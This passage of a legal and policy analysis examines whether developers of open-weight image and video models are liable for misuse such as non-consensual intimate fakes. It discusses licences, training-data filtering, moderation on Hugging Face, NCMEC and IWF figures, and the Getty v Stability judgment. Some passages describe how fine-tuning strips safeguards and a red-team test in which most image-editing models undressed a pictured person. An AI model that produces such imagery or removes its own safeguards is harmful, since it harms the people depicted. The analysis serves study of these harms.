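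A licence's ban on misuse may not bind even the user. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, point out that an acceptable use policy needs some form of consent, and that American courts have been sceptical of terms shown only through a link. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court held that an online customer had not agreed to terms that the shop's website merely linked to. Someone who gets a model from a third party's page may have had even less notice of the terms.

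A developer can also claim copyright infringement, because a person who ignores the conditions of a licence may be copying without permission. Another federal appeals court accepted that argument for free software in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008). The argument works only if the thing copied is protected by copyright. Courts have not settled whether model weights are, and Chae and colleagues think it unlikely, because copyright requires a human author.

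By either route, the right to sue belongs to whoever granted the licence or to someone further down the chain who passed on its terms in their own agreement, and the neighbour is neither. Some legal systems let outsiders enforce a contract made for their benefit, but neither Meta's licence nor Stable Diffusion's gives victims that right.

A developer has little reason to sue on behalf of someone harmed by misuse. It usually doesn't know about the breach, and it would struggle to show a financial loss because it gave the model away. Chae and colleagues cite precedents about software and online shops, but no case in which the developer of an open model sued a downstream user for breaking its use restrictions. Developers have also said little about how else they enforce these restrictions. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reported that all ten leading developers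 surveyed in 2023 published their restrictions, but only three disclosed how they enforced them.

### How often the restrictions survive

The Stable Diffusion licence relies on each person in the chain to pass its bans on. Several groups have checked whether people do this, mostly by comparing the licences declared for models on Hugging Face. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 320,065 pairs of parent and derivative models. The licences differed in 15 percent of the pairs, mostly changing from restrictive to permissive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts sexually explicit uses and requires distributors to pass on its terms. When derivatives of Gemma-licensed models declared a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, permissive licences that don't restrict use.

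*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) applied automatic rules to 908,449 models with a known parent or derivative. In 13.2 percent, restrictive terms from further up the chain had disappeared. The rate must be higher among models with restrictively licensed ancestors, because the total also includes descendants of permissively licensed models. In 8 percent of fine-tuning links, a permissive licence had replaced a restrictive one. Han and colleagues suspect that people who have put money and data into fine-tuning believe the result is theirs to license. Makers of adapters more often declare no licence, and 57 percent of adapters had no licence information, compared with 4.5 percent of their parent models.

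Licence terms seem to be lost most often when models enter applications, but the evidence for this is also the most disputable. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, traced popular models into 136,375 software repositories and judged that 35.5 percent of 362,424 links broke the model's licence. Where the model had an AI-specific licence, such as one with use restrictions, only 0.4 percent of the repositories had a licence of that kind. Under two other sets of rules for judging compliance, which take less account of AI licences, the violation rates were 1.1 and 3.2 percent. A repository may also contain only code that downloads the model from Hugging Face when someone runs it. Its owner can argue that publishing such code does not distribute the model, and so does not require passing on the licence terms.

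People neglect even the modest conditions of permissive licences. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found that 95.8 percent of 4,077 permissively labelled models lacked the full text of the licence. Among applications using models that did include the text and a copyright notice, only 5.75 percent preserved the notice. This should worry developers for their own sake, because the missing text contains the "as is" clause and the exclusion of liability.

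### Would better documents help?

Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. All but two had a model card, a page documenting the model, and about three quarters included something on safety. Often this was only a general warning that the model may generate harmful content, with no description of any testing. Only 21.2 percent had an acceptable use policy, while 61.4 percent used a permissive licence. Popularity made no difference to how thorough the documentation was.

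Alibaba's Qwen models, nearly a fifth of the sample, show how a model's documents can conflict. Alibaba has published a usage policy for them, but the model cards do not mention it, and the models are usually released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants everyone broad rights. Chae and colleagues think such a licence often overrides the policy.

The proposal consists of three documents that refer to one another. The developer would publish a "safety card" disclosing which other models influenced its model, how it trained the model to behave safely, and what happened when testers tried to misuse it, including how much effort it took to remove the safeguards. Anyone publishing a modified version would have to update the card with new tests. A standard acceptable use policy would list the forbidden uses. A revised Apache licence would make that policy binding and let the developer terminate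 the licence for a material breach.

This would remove the contradiction between licence and policy and give honest users clearer notice, but it would not help the developer detect a breach. The draft safety card has a box to tick if no technical means exists to enforce the restrictions. Chae and colleagues use Meta's Llama 4 policy as the standard policy, although it doesn't name non-consensual intimate imagery of adults. They do not address liability law, and they list how to measure whether such documents reduce misuse as an open question.

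Defenders of licence restrictions reply to sceptics that the terms can work without lawsuits. Platforms can make people acknowledge the rules before downloading, collect reports of abuse and remove offending models. There is some evidence for this. When Stability AI's new policy took effect in July 2025, Civitai withdrew Stability's core models from its image generator and announced the removal of sexual and other adult-rated images made with them or their derivatives. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) put the number of images at fewer than 6,000, so the effect was small. The site's ban on models of real people two months earlier mattered more to people at risk of being depicted, and 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributed that ban to payment processors and new legislation.

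Licence terms also inform people who want to comply. SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* explains that a custom model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion remains subject to the same bans. But hobbyists seem to get their sense of responsibility more from the norms of their online communities than from formal policies. In *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) report this from interviews with 19 people in the United States who make and share modified image models. The interviewees were also unsure how responsibility was divided between themselves and the developers of the original models.

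A licence's ban on misuse is some evidence that the developer took care, but a judge may ask whether anyone read the reports of violations. Under German criminal law, terms of use are one factor among several. The English High Court has taken the view that terms of use do not remove a developer's actual control over its model.

Suppose the company in the example published its model under the Stable Diffusion licence. The stranger is bound if a court finds that he accepted the terms or needed the licence. If he uploads an adapter, it will more likely than not carry no licence information, so the app-maker may never learn of the licence's bans on misuse, and the customer has probably never heard of the company. The company could sue the stranger for failing to pass the bans on. The licence does not change the neighbour's own claim against the company in negligence or product liability, however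 strong or weak that claim is. The same ban has more force on the hosted service, because the company can require customers to accept it before they start and can act on a breach.

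## Could the developer have prevented the misuse?

Developers can use a licence to ask people not to misuse a model. They can also add technical safeguards, which can make misuse harder whether or not anyone has read the licence. The history of image and video models since 2022 gives some idea of how much harder.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1.x

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and kept the weights on its own computers. Kamachee and colleagues list the precautions the company reported taking. Before release, it removed sexual images from the training data, tested the model internally and invited outsiders to attack it. Afterward, it checked prompts, images and accounts. These measures backed one another up. If a user got an explicit request past the prompt filter, the model had still learned little about nudity, and a second filter examined the finished picture.

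Stable Diffusion 1.x followed in August with downloadable weights and a filter that users could remove. According to Fortune (2023), Stability's spokesman Motez Bishara said the filter combined keywords with image recognition and returned a blurred picture when it detected nudity. Stability had also run a beta test, though Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the testers had tried to make fake intimate images. None of these measures changed what the weights could produce, which depended on the training data.

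The data came from LAION-5B, a list of web addresses and captions for more than five billion images, which the German non-profit LAION published in March 2022. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that some of the addresses led to CSAM. He compared the list's entries with databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images and found more than 3,200 suspected cases. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them. LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024, but by then developers had trained many models on the original.

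A thousand pictures among billions may have added little to what Stable Diffusion could do. The far larger amount of ordinary pornography probably mattered more, because a model that has learned what naked adults look like and what children look like can combine the two. The finding is better evidence of how carefully the data was assembled, since the tools for such a check existed before anyone trained the model. It is also a point in favour of openness. Thiel could examine LAION's list because it was public, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine the data behind DALL-E 2.

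The two releases differed in their data, filters and form of access, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one safeguard. Comparing Stability's release with its next version comes closer, because both had downloadable weights.

### What changed in version 2.0

Stability released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. It again trained the model on part of LAION-5B, but this time it removed adult content with LAION's own automatic filter. Fortune reports that the company acted after users had made nude pictures resembling celebrities. In an online chat reported by The Verge, Mostaque gave another reason, saying that an open model could not have both children and sexual images in its training data because users could combine them. He was now treating the choice of training data as a way to limit what someone could do illegally with the model, though two months earlier he had placed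 the onus on that person.

Many users disliked the result. One wrote on Reddit that people had abandoned version 2.0 "because it can not generate any NSFW content" ("not safe for work", internet slang for sexual material). Kamachee and colleagues later searched Civitai for sexual images using three explicit terms. They found at least 179,345 hits for the 1.x versions, 128 for the 2.x versions, and at least 300,000 for SDXL, which Stability released in July 2023. Stability's technical report on SDXL doesn't discuss sexual training data, but Kamachee and colleagues infer from the model's popularity that the company had gone back to including it.

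Kamachee and colleagues also counted modified models with a sexual tag, and found 37,075 for Stable Diffusion 1.x, 186 for 2.x and 19,015 for SDXL. Much of the two-hundredfold drop from 1.x to 2.x reflects the general unpopularity of version 2 rather than the effect of filtering. For every ordinary modified model, there were 0.49 sexual ones for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x, which implies roughly 76,000 ordinary models for 1.x and about 900 for 2.x. People who had no interest in sexual images also avoided 2.x, partly because it was worse at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. The researchers accept that changes in the model's design and the community's preferences may have contributed to the drop.

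Still, the sexual share fell by more than half, and a developer evidently can publish weights that very few people use for sexual images. The drop may not mean that fewer people made such images, since version 1.5 remained available and anyone who found 2.0 useless could keep using it.

### Ten families of video models

Kamachee and colleagues suspected that the same thing was happening with video models. On 8 October 2025 they collected the general-purpose video models on Hugging Face from 2024 or later with more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. The ten model families were Alibaba's Wan 2.x, Stability's Stable Video Diffusion and Stable Virtual Camera, HunyuanVideo, LTX-Video, SeedVR2, CogVideoX, AnimateDiff-Lightning, Cosmos and Mochi 1.

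The researchers looked at more than fifty websites, apps and chat groups, most of which gave no search totals, and chose six Reddit forums, Civitai, and a site that archives models from Civitai. Each forum has over 100,000 members, and three of the six specialise in sexual content. On Reddit, the researchers searched for the models' names and recorded the number of hits. On Civitai and the archive, they counted modified models with the sexual-content filter off and then on, and took the difference as the number of sexual models. For videos on Civitai, they used three explicit search terms to count the sexual ones and an empty search with the filter on to count the rest.

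They then calculated each family's share of the sexual hits and the ordinary hits. If a family's share of the sexual hits is larger than its share of the ordinary hits, people use it disproportionately for sexual content. The table gives these percentages for the four families that Kamachee and colleagues single out.

| Model family | Reddit, ordinary | Reddit, sexual | Modified models, ordinary | Modified models, sexual | Civitai videos, ordinary | Civitai videos, sexual |
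|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8 | 40.1 | 41.2 | 62.0 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0 | 45.5 | 8.8 | 7.8 | no figure | no figure |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7 | 6.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| LTX-Video | 10.9 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 1.0 |

Wan and Stable Video Diffusion together account for about 86 percent of the sexual hits on Reddit. But Wan is the only model family that is overrepresented among sexual hits in every count, and the difference is small among Civitai videos because people there use Wan for nearly everything, sexual or not. The other three families are overrepresented in just one count each, so the evidence against them is weaker than Kamachee and colleagues suggest.

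Search hits are also a rough proxy for use. A complaint on a sexual forum that a model refuses to draw nudity counts as a hit for that model. More importantly, sexual content isn't necessarily non-consensual. For legal and ethical reasons, Kamachee and colleagues did not look for intimate fakes of real people. They assumed that a model popular for sexual content would also be popular for such fakes. That is plausible, since the same ability produces both, but they did not test it. They also covered only English-language sites.

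For comparison, they counted discussions of Grok's video generator, a hosted service that deliberately allows sexual content. On Reddit, they found 0.58 sexual hits for every ordinary one for Grok, compared with 1.39 for Wan and 1.04 for Stable Video Diffusion. They collected these figures in November 2025, a few weeks before users began using Grok's image editor on photographs of real people.

Kamachee and colleagues also examined what the ten developers reported doing about intimate fakes. They looked for measures that have some effect even after a model is downloaded: filtering the training data, testing, a period of hosted access before publication, and "unlearning" (further training that suppresses an ability the model already has). Most unlearning methods are fragile, but one experimental method still worked after up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual images, while leaving the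 model able to learn from harmless ones.

Hardly any of the developers reported such measures. Alibaba's technical report on Wan has one sentence about filtering inappropriate training data. Nvidia's report on Cosmos describes tests for sexual content and CSAM. The developers of CogVideoX mentioned filtering and tests in a short email, the only reply to inquiries sent to all ten developers. None of the ten reported unlearning, a staged release or tests after harmful fine-tuning. Five of the licences prohibit non-consensual intimate imagery. Some developers may have done more than they disclosed, or disclosed it in Chinese.

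These results don't establish that missing safeguards cause misuse. Stable Video Diffusion's licence has two passages against intimate fakes, yet the model has the largest share of sexual hits on Reddit. The developer of Mochi 1 reported no safeguards, and the model accounts for less than one percent of the sexual hits both on Reddit and among modified models. People who want sexual videos presumably choose a model that makes good ones. So few safeguards are on record that there is almost nothing to compare, and the best evidence that safeguards work is still the older evidence from Stable Diffusion 2.

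### What the harm figures count

The most widely quoted figures are counts of suspected child abuse reports that online services and the public send to the CyberTipline, run by the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports with some connection to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. But Amazon filed 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and Amazon's reports contained nothing investigators could act on.

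Companies tick the reporting form's single "Generative AI" box for quite different reasons. In the first half of 2025, Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports, and Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that the company had been scanning its own training data for known abuse images. By Amazon's account, none of the material was AI-generated, and the scan was so over-inclusive that many of the matches were false. Much of the apparent surge in reports therefore came from a company doing the check that had been missing for LAION-5B.

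The remaining reports for 2025 include more than 7,000 about users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, and more than 30,000 about users who uploaded a file and typed a prompt to try to generate it. In over 145,000 cases users put an existing abuse file into an AI system without a text prompt, and in another 133,000 NCMEC could not tell how they had used AI. These numbers are serious, though small beside the 21.3 million reports of all kinds that the CyberTipline received that year, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders, often people in the child's own life, directly victimised with AI-made abuse material in 2024 and 2025. The figures also probably reflect hosted systems much better than downloaded ones, because someone who runs a downloaded model at home is not using a service that could report him.

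In *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse material and gets it removed, reported 3,440 photorealistic AI videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The IWF announced this as a rise of 26,362 percent, which means little with a base of 13. But 3,440 videos is a great deal of abuse material, and 65 percent of them fell into the most severe category in British law.

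Two months later, IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026) gave a total of 8,029 AI-generated images and videos for 2025, only 14 percent more than the year before. If videos increased by more than three thousand and the total by about one thousand, still images must have fallen by roughly a third. They have since risen again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025. These swings may partly reflect where the analysts look, but the jump in videos is too large for that explanation alone, and it coincides with the arrival of good video models.

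Nobody keeps a comparable count for adults like the neighbour in the example. Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by the analytics firm Graphika that the websites of 34 providers of synthetic intimate images had more than 24 million visitors in September 2023. This figure only measures interest, because visitors may leave without making an image or may make many of the same woman.

None of these figures identifies which model made the pictures. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) comes closer by studying modified models that reproduce the likeness of an identifiable person. It found almost 35,000 of them available for public download, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. Almost all depicted women. The study concentrated on derivatives of Stable Diffusion and Flux, another family of open image models, so it can't rank these against other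 models, but it does establish that strangers used both families in this way on a large scale.

### What the distribution platforms do

Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people covered all 35,000 of them, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. Users re-uploaded thousands to Hugging Face, which already prohibited sexual content made without explicit consent. Kamachee and colleagues report that some stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them. In the summer of 2025, Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* quoted a Hugging Face spokeswoman, Brigitte Tousignant, who said the company's team was "always working on identifying content that goes against our guidelines" and invited people to report violations. Hugging Face executives had written in Teen Vogue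 that responsibility for deepfake pornography "lies with society as a whole".

Hugging Face stores files and also hosts Spaces, small web applications that let visitors run a model in the browser without a download or a graphics card. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Spaces in three ways in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics.

On 25 June 2026, researchers collected the most popular Spaces for fourteen kinds of generative task. A language model then read the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video and looked for moderation. Three percent checked the finished picture, and none checked the user's prompt or photograph. The audit could detect only moderation written into a Space's code, so it would miss a model that refuses certain requests by itself.

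For the second test, Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore tried the nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and asked, in six plain words, for a topless version. Seven of the nine produced one. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

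Finally, they set up their own image-editing Spaces, which they did not advertise as sexual. For a week, the Spaces recorded requests but returned only an error message. The researchers collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, and 73 percent were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 6.7 percent concerned a minor, and 83 percent sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, who was a woman in 95 percent of cases. Only 3.6 percent of all requests involved a recognisable public figure.

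Bouchaud and Semenzin consider 73 percent a lower bound because their Spaces looked like ordinary photo editors, but the figure could also be too high. Every request failed, and users who reworded a request and tried again were counted more than once. People whom ChatGPT has turned away may also be overrepresented, since they have fewer other tools than people who want a background removed. An AI model did most of the classifying, and nobody knows how many of the photographs showed real people. Even if the true figure were half as large, the operator of an image-editing Space could hardly call such requests unexpected.

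The day after Stan's article appeared, Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Hugging Face. According to her letter (Joint Economic Committee, 2026), the company had acknowledged to the magazine WIRED a "gap" in the adoption of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools. It had said that it was working on the issue, but that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Hassan asked what the company had tried. In France, the children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police's reporting portal and the media regulator (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

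The technical reply has some merit, because Spaces contain code by thousands of different people and there may be no single point where a platform could read every prompt. But a platform can test the applications themselves. In a follow-up on 5 August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically checks whether a Space can make intimate fakes, which AI Forensics had run on the site. Hugging Face could use such a test to decide which Spaces to review or take down, without inspecting anyone's prompts. It could not claim that the files were out of its reach, because these Spaces run on its own infrastructure.

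Moderation has remained patchy since. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site had held more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed their safety training, and many were still there.

### What would have happened anyway

In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues turned the incremental-risk argument that Brooks had put to Congress into a procedure for assessing what they called marginal risk. The procedure is to describe the threat, then establish what people could do without open models and how well existing defences work, and finally assess what open models change. For intimate fakes, the risk without open models is already well above zero. AI tools for undressing people in photographs spread from 2017, and some of the websites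 that sell such pictures claim to have been in business since 2018.

The older tools took skill or time, or gave unconvincing results. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* dates the change to 2023, when general-purpose models made it easy for anybody to target any woman using a single photograph. By this standard, the first good open image model added a great deal. The argument becomes stronger with every later release, because a new model of the same quality adds little while the old ones are still online. It also becomes more convenient for developers, because each can point to the one before, though many small additions may add up to a large one.

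Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and answer it with evidence from online piracy. One review found that removing links to pirated films from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent, even though the films never disappeared. Kamachee and colleagues expect such obstacles to matter even more for intimate fakes, since many of the perpetrators are teenagers with little technical skill. The analogy is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while someone who wants a fake of his neighbour has no lawful substitute and may keep looking. A teenager acting on impulse, though, may lose interest. Direct evidence would be more conclusive, but Kamachee and colleagues cite no measurement of whether fewer people became victims after Stable Diffusion 2.0 or after Civitai's ban.

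Filtering also restricts people who do nothing wrong. Adults may lawfully make erotic pictures of imaginary people or of themselves, and they need nearly the same ability from a model as abusers do, so removing nudity from the training data affects both groups. Bouchaud and Semenzin say they do not object to pornography as such. Filtering also hurts the developer's business, since the users who left version 2.0 included many who built things on top of the model. These drawbacks are a better argument against removing all nudity from the data than for skipping tests or keeping a Space online that undresses strangers.

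Safeguards could also hinder research. Much of the work on unlearning, for example, uses open image models. A staged release is also harder for a university than for a large company because it requires paying for servers. Kamachee and colleagues accept these points and do not propose to ban open-weight models. Filtering and testing would still leave researchers with weights to study.

Determined users can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning, even when the developer has filtered the training data well. This is the oldest objection to relying on safeguards. But most users are not determined, and few of those who are would choose to remove a model's safeguards if a model without them is available.

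### Foreseeable and preventable

By August 2022 it was easy to foresee that people would use an open image model to make intimate fakes. Most deepfakes online were already pornographic. OpenAI had blocked such requests four months earlier, and Stable Diffusion itself came with a filter for sexual images. Researchers had reported pornography in LAION's previous, smaller dataset in 2021. It was less obvious before Thiel's report that LAION-5B contained confirmed CSAM, though a developer could have looked for it. The companies that published video models in 2024 and 2025 could learn from what had happened with Stable Diffusion. No developer could foresee that a particular customer would target a particular neighbour, but fire regulations, for example, require precautions from builders who can't know who will start a fire.

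The misuse was preventable if that means a reasonable precaution would have reduced the number of fakes. The record of Stable Diffusion 2 and the weak technical skills of many abusers make this likely, though nobody has measured the reduction. No safeguard would have stopped every abuser of a published model, just as no precaution stops every burglary.

How much a safeguard reduces misuse also depends on whom it hinders. The customer in the example never encounters it, because he uses the finished app. One competent person can undo a safeguard and pass the result to thousands of others, so the safeguard has to discourage people from modifying the model or keep their modified versions from spreading. The 186 sexual models based on Stable Diffusion 2 suggest that modifiers can be deterred, at least while another model is easier to modify. If every developer filtered its data, some modifiers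 would still make the effort, and prompt removal of their models by platforms would then matter more than the filter.

Whether the company in the example could have prevented the misuse therefore depends largely on timing. Careful filtering might have delayed the undressing app for months or longer if the company's model was the first of its quality, but if five similar models were already online, the stranger would probably have picked another. Either way, no one can say with confidence that the neighbour would have been spared. It is much easier to find out whether the company examined its training data and fine-tuned the model for nudity as a test before publishing it, and what it did with the results.

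## Who released Stable Diffusion, and who controls what it produces?

In January 2023 the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London. Getty sells licences for photographs, and until a customer pays, the pictures on its websites carry a grey banner with the name Getty Images or iStock. Stable Diffusion's training data included pictures with these banners, and the model sometimes reproduced them, more or less garbled, on the images it generated. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave the High Court's judgment, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, on 4 November 2025. She decided who had published the first version of Stable Diffusion and whether its users alone control what it produces.

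Getty originally also accused Stability of infringing copyright by training the model on its photographs, but it dropped this claim near the end of the trial in June 2025 because there was no evidence that anyone had trained the model in the United Kingdom. It also dropped a complaint about images that resembled its own photographs, since Stability had by then blocked the prompts that produced them. Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025) describes the method as negative matching, a check on what users enter. Such a check presumably works only on Stability's hosted services. Getty was left with a trade mark claim about the watermarks, a related claim for passing off (misleading customers about who stands behind a product), and a narrower copyright claim about bringing the model into the United Kingdom.

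Stability admitted that Stable Diffusion could generate Getty's watermarks. But it argued that such images result from a third party's use of the model, and that they are neither Stability's statements nor its legal responsibility. It also denied using Getty's trade marks in the course of trade, and said watermarks would appear only if users deliberately contrived them. The same argument about third-party use could also be made about the fake of the neighbour.

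### Who published version 1?

Stable Diffusion grew out of research at CompVis, a computer vision group at universities in Munich and Heidelberg. In December 2021, Robin Rombach of CompVis, Patrick Esser of the company Runway and others published a paper on generating images in a compressed form, which takes less computing power than working with every pixel. CompVis put the code and weights of such a model online the same month. Stable Diffusion later used the same design, but Stability AI was not responsible for the earlier model.

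Mostaque then agreed to let Rombach and a colleague use an Amazon computing cluster that Stability had access to. LAION, which also received computing services from Stability, provided the list of training images. The researchers trained versions 1.1 to 1.4 on the cluster. On 22 August 2022, the weights appeared on CompVis's Hugging Face page and the code on its GitHub page. Stability announced the release on its website the same day, linked to both pages, and recommended DreamStudio, its commercial website for using the model without downloading it. Rombach joined Stability as head of research that autumn.

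Getty said that Stability had released the model through CompVis's pages, while Stability said that CompVis had released it. This dispute mattered most for the copyright claim, which concerned copies of the model entering the country, because DreamStudio's users never receive a copy.

Getty argued that a company controls a product's release if it raises money for the product, brands it and decides when it comes out. Getty relied on Stability's admission that it had "launched" Stable Diffusion, and on messages from the summer of 2022. Mostaque had asked for support for "our cutting edge open image model" and told Amazon that the CompVis team was "part of team stability now". In July he told colleagues that they would release the model on the GitHub pages of both CompVis and Stability.

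Before Stable Diffusion's release, at least one person close to it was worried about who would be blamed for misuse. On 8 August Apolinário Passos, apparently an engineer at Hugging Face, wrote in a chat with Stability's staff that someone might generate "horrible things" with the open model and post them as examples of Stable Diffusion. It would then be hard to explain that Stability's service, which had the same name, would have filtered them out. He suggested giving the academic model a different name to keep CompVis and Stability apart, but it came out two weeks later under the shared name. The judge treated the message only as a sign that Passos considered the model CompVis's product, but it is also evidence that the misuse was foreseeable.

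The judge read the other messages as collaborators talking to each other. Christoph Schuhmann of LAION had assumed that the partners would announce Stable Diffusion as a joint effort, and nobody contradicted him. Stability's announcement of 10 August credited Esser and Rombach with leading the work. It linked to CompVis's pages, and the Stability GitHub page that Mostaque had mentioned did not yet exist. The licence's copyright line did not mention Stability. In her view, the links showed people where to find the files but did not amount to supplying them.

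Paying for the computers did not make Stability the publisher either. Under English law, funding, commissioning or even procuring an infringement of a trade mark or copyright is not the same as committing it. The UK Supreme Court held in *Lifestyle Equities v Ahmed* (2024) that someone who does so may be jointly liable with the infringer, but only if they know the facts that make the act wrongful. Getty had expressly declined in March 2025 to allege that Stability was jointly liable with Rombach, CompVis or Runway, so the judge did not consider joint liability.

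Stability's defence that someone else had released the model therefore succeeded, but the judge found only that the company had no direct liability for version 1 as downloaded from CompVis's pages. She did not decide the harder question of whether Stability had helped the people who released it. The fundraising emails and donated computers are weak evidence that Stability published the files, but they might have been better evidence that it helped. The judge also had little evidence to work with, since one witness confirmed where the files were and she otherwise had to rely on documents.

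Stability was still responsible for version 1 on its own services. The High Court of Justice cites a press report from October 2022 that DreamStudio, one of those services, had more than 1.5 million users, who had created over 170 million images. By then people had downloaded the open version more than 200,000 times. Stability could not use the defence at all for version 2.0, released that November, because it trained that model from scratch and published it on its own pages, under a licence that listed the company as a copyright owner. The company in the example is in the same position, since it also trained and published its own model.

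### The dispute over version 1.5

In October 2022, Runway published version 1.5 on its own Hugging Face page. Stability asked Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied publicly that Esser and Rombach had developed Stable Diffusion, and thanked Stability for donating the computing power to retrain it. By his account, Stability was a sponsor with no claim to the model.

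The London case did not settle who released version 1.5. Getty originally included that version in its claim but later removed it, and the judge mentions it only as an "unofficial" version. Her reasoning about the earlier versions suggests that the publisher is the organisation that puts the files on its own page, which for version 1.5 would be Runway. Stability asked Hugging Face to remove the file, so it evidently thought it had some say over it. But the request did not succeed, and it is also evidence that Stability had not approved the release.

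Who released Stable Diffusion matters in practice because version 1.5 was still available to users who disliked the filtered version 2.0. A victim who sued over an image made with version 1.5 might first have to find out which of several organisations to sue, and might learn that the best-known one had a good defence. Claimants usually avoid this problem by alleging joint liability, which Getty chose not to do.

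### "A tool controlled by the user"

For the versions that Stability released or offered on its own services, the dispute was about who controlled what the model produced. A company infringes a trade mark only if the company itself uses the mark in the course of trade. Stability relied on decisions by the European Union's highest court that protected online businesses from liability for what their customers did with other companies' trade marks.

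In the Google case, advertisers had paid for their advertisements to appear when people searched for a rival's brand. The court held that the advertisers were using the brand and that Google, although paid, had only created the technical conditions for that use. It likewise held that the sellers on eBay, rather than eBay itself, use the brand names in their offers. Amazon was not using a perfume maker's mark when it stored infringing bottles for an outside seller without knowing about the infringement, because only the seller intended to put them on the market. A garage that had lost its authorisation from Mercedes-Benz was not liable for old online advertisements that it had tried to have removed, because use requires active behaviour and direct or indirect control over the act.

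Getty replied, and the judge agreed, that Stability was much more active than these businesses. Stability had trained the model, could have filtered watermarked pictures out of the training data, and had supplied the model to the public. The model then generated the image that carried the mark, whereas Amazon had only stored somebody else's bottles.

The judge drew heavily on the cross-examination of Getty's technical expert, Professor Farid. Stability's barrister, Hugo Cuddigan, put it to him that the model was "a tool controlled by the user", and that a more detailed prompt gave the user more control. Farid accepted this in part, but said that users have no control over what a model was trained on or over any filters on the prompt and the result. A user who asks for a dog, he said, will not get one if the training images included no dogs. He said he would have "100% control because I am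 dropping every pixel into the image" in Photoshop, whereas with Stable Diffusion he pushes a button at some point and no longer controls what comes out. Mostaque had been comparing Stable Diffusion to Photoshop since 2022. In his closing speech Cuddigan still maintained that the user was completely in control, but he accepted that this was an overstatement when the judge questioned him.

The judge accepted calling Stable Diffusion a tool "in simple terms", but said this was "not a complete description". The model's abilities come largely from patterns in its training data.

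The judge's conclusion depended on who controlled the particular feature that Getty complained about, and the technical evidence on that was clear. The conclusion does not require users to have complete control over a tool, which few tools give anyone. A developer therefore could not rebut it by pointing out that nobody holds a camera's manufacturer responsible for a picture, even though the photographer does not choose every pixel.

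Experts for both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion produces Getty's watermark because its training images included the watermark. A model trained on the same picture too many times may memorise the whole picture, and one trained on many different pictures with the same banner can memorise the banner and put it on new ones. The experts mentioned a study in which models had memorised images that occurred between 200 and 3,000 times in the training data, though they could not say whether the same range applied to watermarks. From version 1.2, the people training the model excluded any picture that an automatic filter rated more than 50 percent likely to have a watermark, but the filter missed some. When asked whether watermarks appeared because Stability had failed to remove the marked pictures, Stability's own expert, Professor Brox, answered, "Yes; that is my guess."

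The user had not asked for a watermark and did not want one, since it spoils the picture. Stability itself argued that no relevant consumer would try to generate watermarks, and the judge reasoned from this that the user could hardly be the one controlling whether they appeared.

### Control over a downloaded copy

The judge accepted that Stability had more control over its hosted services than over downloads. Ms Hodesdon, a Stability employee, described how programs on the company's servers checked users' prompts and the finished images. The programs altered prompts that named celebrities and could return an error message in place of a harmful image, but Stability could not apply these controls to downloaded copies.

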